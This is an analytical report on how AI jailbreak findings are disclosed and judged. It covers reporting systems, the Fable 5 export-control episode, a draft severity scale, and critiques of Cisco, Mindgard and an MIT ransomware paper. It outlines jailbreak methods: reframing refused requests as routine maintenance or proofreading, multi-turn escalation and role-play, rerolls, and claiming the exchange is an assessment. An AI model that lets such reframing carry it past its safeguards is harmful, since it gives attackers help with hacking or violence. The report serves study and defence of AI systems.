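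The same 34 authors proposed a standard flaw report. It would name the system, give dates, explain how to reproduce the flaw and identify the policy it breaks. For harmful answers, they also want figures on how often such answers appear. These would help a company distinguish a method that works half the time from one that worked once by chance, and would require the finder to measure the frequency before reporting the flaw.

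British officials have been more cautious. In *From bugs to bypasses*, published by the AI Security Institute in September 2025, the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre welcomed bounties for getting past safeguards, but warned that sorting through the reports takes a lot of work and that a company should get its basic security in order first. They also said a programme needs a clear scope and reports that staff can track and reproduce. They supported programmes through which the public can report jailbreaks, but left open how public those programmes should be. Reporting a jailbreak is different from publishing it, so the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* could mislead readers.

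Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would take reports all year, check who sent them, and grade each jailbreak on a published scale. It would then warn every affected company and the relevant governments at once, under a time-limited embargo. After that it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty with money from the companies, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

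Those figures would be the most valuable part, because nobody can currently compare how fast the companies respond. But the companies would be paying for a body whose job includes embarrassing them, and they could leave. A single store of working weapons jailbreaks would also attract spies and thieves. The authors have a modest interest too, because the clearing house would need outside specialists to check answers, and Gleave's FAR.AI does that kind of testing.

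They also propose a more modest change that companies could adopt at once. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They could also warn governments and other affected developers. This would satisfy nearly all of the companies' reasons for secrecy, and it is hard to see a good objection to it.

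FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues describe, is the closest thing that exists to a clearing house for reports of AI flaws. They looked at 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that someone whose jailbreak worked on a dozen products might spend a day or more filling in the forms.

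With FLARE-AI, the finder fills in one form of up to 30 fields, six of them required. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should get it. The finder chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it by hand. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, to avoid creating a store of reports that thieves could target.

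One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts can review a report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue public notes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. This lets an unknown researcher reach companies through an organisation those companies already deal with.

So far FLARE-AI is a demonstration. When it launched on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and watched security researchers try early versions on real flaws. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It cannot make a company answer, and it needs more care with dangerous material. One of its three opening questions is about sexual abuse of children, and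 those cases are diverted to the proper authorities. None of the questions checks for instructions for a weapon, which a finder should not send to a long list of recipients.

Industry groups are building their own channels. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a confidential exchange for security incidents involving AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). If every group sets up its own exchange, people who find flaws will again have to fill in many separate forms.

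### What a responsible publication should state

None of these bodies has to exist before a small lab can disclose a finding properly. Whatever it withholds, its paper or blog post should give at least the following:

- the exact models and versions, the dates of the tests, and whether the lab used the public website, the paid interface for programmers or another company's product (developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix anything);
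- the number of requests and tries, who or what judged the answers, how many of them people read, and how often the same requests succeeded without the attack;
- who checked that the worst answers were accurate enough to be dangerous, or a plain statement that nobody did;
- which companies the authors told, when, what they sent and what came back, even if it was only an automated reply;
- whether the companies have made a fix, and whether the authors tested it;
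- what the authors have withheld, why, and how a qualified person can ask to see it;
- who paid for the work, what the authors or their employers sell, and whether any agreement gave a company a say in the text.

Whether the company has fixed the flaw is the one detail that might help an attacker, because it could reveal that the method still works. A lab can withhold this detail during an embargo, as long as it says it is doing so and gives the date when it will disclose it.

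## Claude Fable 5: an unpublished report and a government order

Almost none of that information is public for what was probably the most consequential jailbreak report of 2026. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Within days the US government had, for the first time, used export controls against an AI model already on general sale. The report remains unpublished, so outsiders have had to judge it from statements by companies and officials with a lot at stake, and from the account of one expert who read it at Anthropic's request.

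### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations so that they could find and fix software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, with classifiers set to block even many requests that were probably harmless.

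Amazon's researchers got past some of these safeguards within two days and told Anthropic. According to two people familiar with Amazon cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. By this account, the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) instead reports that Amazon called officials that evening to share the report, and that at least five other companies also called them. Those companies' findings, if they had any, are not public.

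The government phoned Anthropic at 1 pm on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios. Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without approval. US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even inside the country, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, timed the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute and got its first error at 9:59 pm.

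On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique.

### Pliny's screenshots and Amazon's report

A well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5, separately from Amazon's claim. Pliny posted on X that the model had given useful information on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives, and included screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt (its standing instructions). Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. The screenshots are not enough to settle the disagreement without a success rate and an expert's check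 of the answers.

Pliny's evidence was public, but very few people have seen Amazon's. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Amazon's finding and a claim by another, unnamed researcher reportedly alarmed the administration. That researcher may have been Pliny, but the administration's public account mentions only a jailbreak from a trusted partner. Anthropic's objections to Pliny's screenshots have no bearing on whether Amazon's report was sound.

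Amazon's researchers reworded a request that Fable 5 had refused so that it sounded like routine software maintenance, then developed the answers further by hand. They tried this on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws. This outline comes from *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a Luta Security blog post by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, who was the outside expert. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

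### What each party had seen and stood to gain

Amazon would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested Fable 5, and said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks. It is unclear whose idea the test was. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

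Amazon has conflicting interests. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which had recently filed to list its shares, and it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, but it also develops competing models. The warning doesn't look much like an attack on a rival, since a shutdown was likely to cost Amazon money, though Jassy may not have expected one. The people familiar with Amazon say he told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

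The administration had Amazon's findings and perhaps those of other companies, but it has published no evidence. Its fullest public explanation came on 13 June from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) shows that Sacks introduced his post as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand.

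Sacks still had a serious argument. The guardrails separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had said were too dangerous for general release, so a way past the guardrails is hard to dismiss as trivial. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from a non-profit with no obvious stake in the dispute, made much the same point.

But the administration already had a separate dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some AI export controls may be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its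 motive.

There is also some evidence that the Amazon report was only part of the reason for the order. According to a Washington Post story relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic had lost officials' trust by giving Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on a government-approved list. Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If any of these worries drove the decision, the severity of the order is weak evidence of how severe the jailbreak was.

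Anthropic had read the report and called the jailbreak narrow. It had a strong financial incentive to do so, with investors valuing the company at $965 billion and a share listing ahead. On 12 June it wrote that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, but on 30 June Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

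Anthropic still described all this as routine defensive work. But when it later described Fable 5's safeguards, it listed exploit development among the activities the classifiers should block. By that standard, at least one answer looks like a failure of the safeguards, though the demonstration may have been harmless.

Moussouris created the Pentagon's first bug bounty and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In an interview with The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. She concluded that Fable 5 had repaired code and helped test the repair, which is what defenders need it to do. The Atlantic called the document the White House's report, while most other accounts attribute it to Amazon.

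Her company advises others on handling vulnerabilities and had nothing obvious to gain from this verdict. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the body she was criticising, which probably made speaking out less comfortable. But she had fought broad export controls on security tools for years, and Anthropic could easily have guessed what she would think of this one. Anthropic had the most to lose and chose the only outside reader itself, whereas a journal's editor chooses the referees for a paper. Her account is specific enough for Amazon or the government to correct if it is wrong, and neither appears to have done so publicly.

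Kahn (2026) reported in *'Fix this code'* that an unnamed source told Axios the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". That does not address her reading of the paper. About 100 security professionals supported her in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, but by her own account her colleagues had not read the paper. They use many AI models at work, so their letter is useful evidence about what other models can do, but it provides no independent check on Amazon's findings.

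### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. The Anthropic source said the government issued a sudden ultimatum without giving details of the threat. Nobody has published notes of the calls.

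In both accounts, Anthropic kept the model running until the order came, so the claim that it declined to withdraw Fable 5 is well supported. The claim that it refused a fix is less well supported, because Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. It announced one 18 days after the order. It could have suspended the model while it worked on the classifier, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this would have prevented the order.

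Moussouris thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right, judging by Anthropic's own account. It says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but admits it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about restrictions on coding and blocked questions in basic biology. Moussouris was still unhappy on 2 July, when she wrote a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders", which is listed under her name in *Insights*.

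### What weaker models could do

Anthropic's best evidence that the jailbreak didn't matter came from giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. It found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It then asked eight models to produce the one exploit demonstration, and all of them did, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

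Whether a jailbreak matters depends on a comparison like this, because an attacker can choose between models. Suppose a jailbroken model finds 60 of the 100 flaws in a test program. If a model that anyone can use finds the same 60, the attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak. If the public model finds only five of them, the jailbreak gives the attacker 55 more. The jailbroken model's success rate is 60% in both cases, so readers can't tell from that rate alone whether the jailbreak is harmless or dangerous.

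Anthropic published very little about how it ran the test, omitting the wording of the requests, the number of tries, and any hints the models received. "Many" less capable models found the vulnerabilities, which leaves open whether others failed. Some of the vulnerabilities were public knowledge, so a model might have recognised them from its training data instead of working them out.

A more important limitation is that Amazon's tasks seem to have been easy. If weaker models can do everything in a test, the test cannot show whether the technique would have unlocked Fable 5's stronger abilities. To find out, researchers would need to collect flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then see how many Fable 5, with its original safeguards, finds using Amazon's technique. Anthropic has the models it would need. It states that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos,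 but it has not published the results of such an experiment.

This could also explain why the two sides disagreed so completely. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were not the same kind of threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic replied, in effect, that Amazon had obtained nothing from Fable 5 that those models couldn't provide. Both statements could be true if the model is dangerous but the jailbreak gives access only to its ordinary abilities.

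Comparing a jailbroken model with its rivals is a good way to judge one jailbreak, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether such models should be on general sale. If five companies sell models that are equally good at hacking, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because attackers could use any of the other four. Yet the five together might have made attackers much more capable than they were a year earlier.

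### CAISI's verdict, in Anthropic's words

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested the company's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published anything on the subject, and it may not have been free to. According to the Center for AI Safety, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

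The closest thing to confirmation was a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes the post. The post shows that the government was satisfied enough to lift the controls, but not what CAISI tested or how well the safeguards performed.

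Anthropic's claims grew stronger as others repeated them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributed the company's summary to CAISI's researchers and put "extraordinarily strong" in quotation marks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reported that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, although Anthropic never claimed that CAISI had verified it. CyberScoop's article on the lifting of the controls raised the figure to 99.9%, which would let one attempt in 1,000 through, whereas "over 99%" could mean almost one in 100.

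Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts the figure is based on. Even if the classifier had blocked every attempt, Anthropic would have needed about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%. The figure also covers only Amazon's technique.

Other testers had already bypassed the launch version's safeguards. According to SC Media, the UK's AI Security Institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to extend it to longer tasks that the model carries out in several steps. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces this result to Anthropic's model card for Fable 5. Anthropic says neither the Institute nor anyone else found a universal jailbreak.

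"Extraordinarily strong" may still be a fair description compared with other companies' safeguards, since CNAS notes that the same Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The British jailbreak sounds more serious than Amazon's because it covered exploitation and multi-step work, yet it did not lead to a shutdown. Officials may have worried more about Amazon's technique because it took little skill. They may also have paid more attention to a call from Amazon's chief executive than to a passage in a long technical document.

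### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June the companies and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that have access to Mythos. It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores four things:

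- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total gives a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software. If capability gain scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

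A model might refuse to look for security holes in a village competition's website, but agree when the user calls the job proofreading. If it then reports that the administrator's password is "password", the jailbreak is CJS-0, because anyone could have guessed that and the capability gain is zero. The rating would be the same even if the trick worked first time or someone had already posted it on a forum.

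If the same jailbreak got the model to find serious vulnerabilities that no other tool can find, in many kinds of software, it would score near the top of the scale. Capability gain and breadth would both be high. Ease of weaponization would also be high because the jailbreak works the first time, and discoverability would get the maximum score because the jailbreak is public.

The first score can change over time even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

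A jailbreak technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero on discoverability, and publishing it would raise the score. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger. But if companies fix the most severe jailbreaks first, a finder who stays quiet may wait longer for a fix than one who publishes.

### Who does the scoring

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored zero for capability gain and been graded CJS-0 (informational) on the scale that Anthropic drafted. Yet Anthropic lost its main product for nearly three weeks because of that jailbreak. Capability gain is a sensible place to start, but the lowest possible grade can depend on a single test that only the developer may be able to run.

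Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, objects that companies would maintain the scale that others use to judge those companies' models. The writer would prefer an independent industry body to take over, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. He discloses that he is a founding member of that project. He points out that Anthropic's four criteria leave out what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

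CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and assess their severity. This would provide the independent comparison that was missing in June. CNAS also wants to measure how well a jailbreak keeps working over a long conversation or a multi-step task, which Anthropic's criteria don't address separately.

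However, the government would also decide when a jailbreak could become public, and it was a party to the dispute in June, when it published no evidence. Outside researchers would have more reason to trust its grades if it had to publish its reasoning and comparison results, with the dangerous details removed.

Anthropic still describes its scale as an early draft and has invited criticism of it. The company names those helping to write the scale, but no company that has committed to using it.

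## Security companies that publish research: Cisco, Mindgard and Safe Security

Cisco, Mindgard and Safe Security sell security products, so their interest in alarming findings is simpler than Amazon's conflicting interests in the Fable 5 dispute. All three have put their names to such findings since 2025. Two Safe Security employees co-wrote the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, which was discredited once people who track ransomware gangs read it. Cisco's and Mindgard's findings have held up better, though not as well as the headlines suggest.

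### Where Cisco's 88% comes from

In late July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers had got potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Constantin (2026) relayed the story for The Next Web in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, under a headline that added "Attack success rates hit 88%."

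Cisco does not appear to have published a report on the biological test. The summary in Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon* gives no success rate, number of attempts or definition of success. The 88% seems to come from a broader study that Cisco had released two months earlier. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reported a rate of 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off. That rate covers every kind of request in the test, from murder to getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. It is very unlikely to be a result for biological weapons alone, because most subjects had only five attacks per model, which cannot produce a rate of 88%.

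Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made about 466 attacks per model in which the attacker could adjust to the replies, for example by playing a role or escalating gradually. Here are the attack success rates, in percent, for nine of the models:

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
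| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

The difference between Grok and Claude is far too large to be due to chance. But the 6,986 multi-turn attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, and attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. Counting conversations instead of attacks widens the margin of error on Grok's 88% from about three percentage points to about six. Smaller differences, such as 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 16% for Claude Opus 4.6, could then easily be due to chance.

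The rates for Amazon's three Nova models fell by 26 to 35 points in the longer conversations. An attacker with several messages can always begin with the single prompt that works best, so the drop suggests that the two columns differ in more than the number of messages. The two tests used different techniques, and probably different requests. These differences may also account for some of Gemini's 55-point rise, so the rise doesn't show the effect of persistence alone.

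The scoring is the weakest part of the study. An attack counted as a success if the model gave the attacker what they wanted, according to labels that Cisco's team had already attached to the data. Conley and Chang treat the reliability of those labels, and how many were checked by a person, as outside the scope of their report. The team also picked many of the prompts because they were known to work. Conley and Chang disclose this and warn that the rates describe this set of prompts, not how often models fail in ordinary use.

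Cisco's most convincing result is the comparison between Grok with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate from 88% to 43%, with the same model and the same test. Labelling errors may have differed between the two settings, but that could hardly explain a 45-point drop. Customers can also act on this finding by changing a setting, without buying anything from Cisco.

The report's wording is less careful than its tables. Conley and Chang write in the subtitle that leading closed models "Collapse Under Iterative Pressure", yet ten of the 15 resisted more than three-quarters of the multi-turn attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) gave the range of results correctly but reported that success rates climbed sharply for every model, when they did not for any of the three Nova models.

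Cisco's tests have grown a great deal since January 2025, when it reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, had failed on every harmful prompt in a test that used only 50. In a later study of open models, Cisco reported bypassing safety measures in 64% of conversations with several questions and 13% of those with one, according to Newswav's *Most safety precautions for AI tools can be bypassed within a few*.

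The idea that long conversations weaken safeguards also has some support from OpenAI, one of the affected companies. Digital Trends, citing the Journal, reported that by 2024 OpenAI's own tests had shown that extended questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. Experts in biology and terrorism found some of ChatGPT's answers dangerously accurate, but they were reading conversations with ordinary users. Neither Digital Trends nor Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* mentions experts checking the answers that Cisco obtained.

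### Mindgard and the last two chatbots

In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that eight of the ten chatbots they tested gave advice on planning school shootings. The exceptions were Claude and Snapchat's My AI. On 6 May Mindgard published *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning*, in which one of its researchers described getting such advice from both and said this brought the total to ten.

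That total combines two different tests. CNN tested all ten chatbots, while Mindgard reports using jailbreaks only on the two that had passed CNN's test, Claude and My AI. Mindgard also acknowledges that its conditions differed from CNN's. The result is evidence that jailbreaks can make Claude and My AI fail, but not that these two are as likely as the other eight to help a teenager who simply asks.

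Mindgard's researcher had obtained instructions for an explosive from Claude before bringing up CNN's report. Claude then produced a plan for a shooting after "a few rerolls", meaning fresh answers to the same message. Mindgard does not give the number of rerolls, say how many other approaches failed, or name anyone outside the company who checked the instructions. It mentions Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one passage and Sonnet 4.6 in another, and does not make clear which one wrote the plan.

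My AI was easier to manipulate. The researcher told it that the exchange was an assessment, and one or two prompts were enough. Some of the published excerpts, including one about being remembered, contain encouragement but no instructions. Such encouragement is appalling, but it is different from practical help with an attack. Mindgard also reports getting a recipe for an explosive from My AI.

Snap, which owns Snapchat, replied to Mindgard in less than a day. Its security team wrote that the behaviour "may not be ideal" but was not a direct security vulnerability for Snapchat's users or systems. The team pointed to a disclaimer that users see before they chat, and closed the report. Mindgard disagreed with Snap's reasoning but praised its handling of the report. The reply is useful evidence that My AI produced the answers, because Snap had reviewed the report and, by Mindgard's account,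 did not deny it.

Mindgard followed Anthropic's disclosure page and wrote to a safety address. Anthropic replied with what looked like an automated message about appealing an account ban. Mindgard answered the same day that it wasn't writing about a ban, and had heard nothing more when it published. It mentions five further follow-ups, but its dated timeline lists only two. Neither company appears to have announced a fix.

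Mindgard's own timing is open to criticism. It dates its discovery to 7 February but did not email Anthropic until 17 April, nearly ten weeks later. It published 19 days after that email and gave Snap only a week, whereas CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. The February date must refer to earlier findings, such as the explosive instructions, because CNN's report came out in March. Mindgard gives no date for the shooting plans.

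The sales pitch is most obvious in the claims made without numbers. The researcher writes that Claude will answer "almost any request" and calls chatbot safeguards "often flimsy and performative". A list of 50 requests, with the number of tries and refusals for each, would let readers judge whether these claims are fair.

### How 80% of ransomware attacks became "AI-driven"

The Safe Security case concerns criminals' use of AI, not tests of a model, but the finding reached the public in much the same way. On 10 April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand money. The study was a working paper, which researchers circulate before any peer review, and it came out under the name of MIT Sloan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's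 business school.

Two of the four authors, Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker, belonged to MIT Sloan's cybersecurity programme. The others were Vidit Baxi, a co-founder of Safe Security, and Sharavanan Raajah, one of its threat researchers. Safe Security sells AI software that estimates a company's cyber risk, and the paper urges executives to embrace AI in managing that risk.

The percentage can be reconstructed from the paper's tables. The team labelled eight ransomware gangs "AI-enabled", counted every attack by those gangs in 2024 (2,272), and divided by 2,811, which they described as the total number of recorded ransomware events. But 2,811 is exactly the number of attacks that a later table lists for ten gangs in 2024, the same eight plus Play (340) and Medusa (199).

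2,272 ÷ (2,272 + 340 + 199) = 2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.8%

So the "total" apparently counts only these ten ransomware gangs. The later table's heading also describes all ten, including Play and Medusa, as associated with AI, which would make the share 100%.

Counting by gang also inflates the result. If a gang carried out 100 attacks and used a chatbot to polish one email, all 100 would count as AI-enabled. Siegel and colleagues gave no rule for how much AI a gang had to use, or in how many attacks, to be labeled AI-enabled.

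They had little evidence for the labels either. For four of the eight gangs, including LockBit with 815 attacks, they cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of those advisories mentions AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, they cited a web page whose title is a prediction about AI-driven attacks in 2025, which isn't evidence of what the gang did in 2024. Judging by the titles of the sources, Funksec's label has the best support, because the security firm Check Point had written about that gang's use of AI, but Funksec carried out only 74 of the 2,811 attacks, less than 3%.

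The claim also grew stronger as it was repeated. The body of the paper attributed 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but the executive summary said that AI "drives" the attacks. An MIT Sloan article in September was headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. That month, Sivesind (2025) said in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data".

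### The withdrawal

Specialists objected publicly in late October, more than six months after the date on the paper. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and wrote that it described almost every major gang, without evidence, as using AI. He pointed out that Emotet, one of the paper's examples of AI-like behaviour, had not existed for years. The paper also gives WannaCry as an example of an AI-powered attack. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop that attack in 2017, said he had laughed at the title and laughed harder at the methodology.

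MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Siegel said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with a figure given to two decimal places.

MIT Sloan also gave its September article a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The current version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has an editor's note about the removal of references to the paper. The note does not mention what was wrong with the paper, so readers who remember the 80% figure would not learn there that it was unsupported.

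Gooding also criticised the lack of openness about who funded and reviewed the work. Companies pay to take part in the MIT programme, which she describes as a corporate consortium, and the paper cites Safe Security's own marketing material. Gooding was writing for Socket, which is also a security vendor, but anyone can check whether the CISA advisories mention AI.

The critics did not dispute that criminals use AI. Gooding cites a 2025 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which found that criminals were using it for phishing emails, cloned voices and research on targets. The AI-driven malware that ENISA described was still limited to demonstrations, so the figure needed far stronger evidence than the paper offered.

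### How much a sales motive matters

The 80% figure was wrong because of a bad denominator and unsupported labels, mistakes that academics with nothing to sell could also have made. Safe Security's commercial interest may help explain why nobody on the team questioned such a convenient number. MIT's name probably also made outsiders less suspicious, much as Sapienza's can draw attention away from DexAI's double role in the poetry study.

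A firm with a commercial interest can also mislead the public by publishing only some of its results, even if every published number is right. Suppose a security firm tests ten models, and eight of them give unsafe answers to 5% of prompts and two to 80%. The average is 20%, but if the firm publishes only the two bad results, readers will think it is 80%. Cisco's report largely avoids this problem because it includes models that did well, and the company also keeps a public leaderboard. Mindgard published two successes but did not say how many attempts failed.

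A company's choice of test matters as much as its choice of which results to publish. Cisco's test partly used prompts that were already known to work, and Mindgard targeted the two chatbots that had passed someone else's test. Both are reasonable ways to look for weaknesses but poor ways to measure how often a chatbot helps someone dangerous. A firm that sells protection has little reason to pay for a study that measures this.

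Vendors' research still deserves attention. They employ people who break into systems for a living, and they can afford to run tens of thousands of prompts. Other evaluators have interests too, and those that depend on AI developers for money or access may have a reason to be lenient. Companies with commercial interests also find real flaws. Amazon, for example, reported a Fable 5 bypass that Anthropic later blocked.

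The evidence is a better guide than the motive, and its quality differs a lot between these cases. Cisco stated how many attacks it made and compared models within the same test, so a reader can see that Grok's result is much worse than Claude's even while doubting the exact percentages. Mindgard didn't say how many attempts it made, but Snap's reply makes it likely that at least some of the answers were real. Cisco has published neither a count nor the answers for the biological test, so the public has little more than Cisco's word that the safeguards failed.

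None of these publications contains enough raw data for an outsider to relabel the results. Cisco could partly remedy this with little effort by having people check a few hundred of its labels and publishing the error rate for each model, which wouldn't require releasing any dangerous answers.

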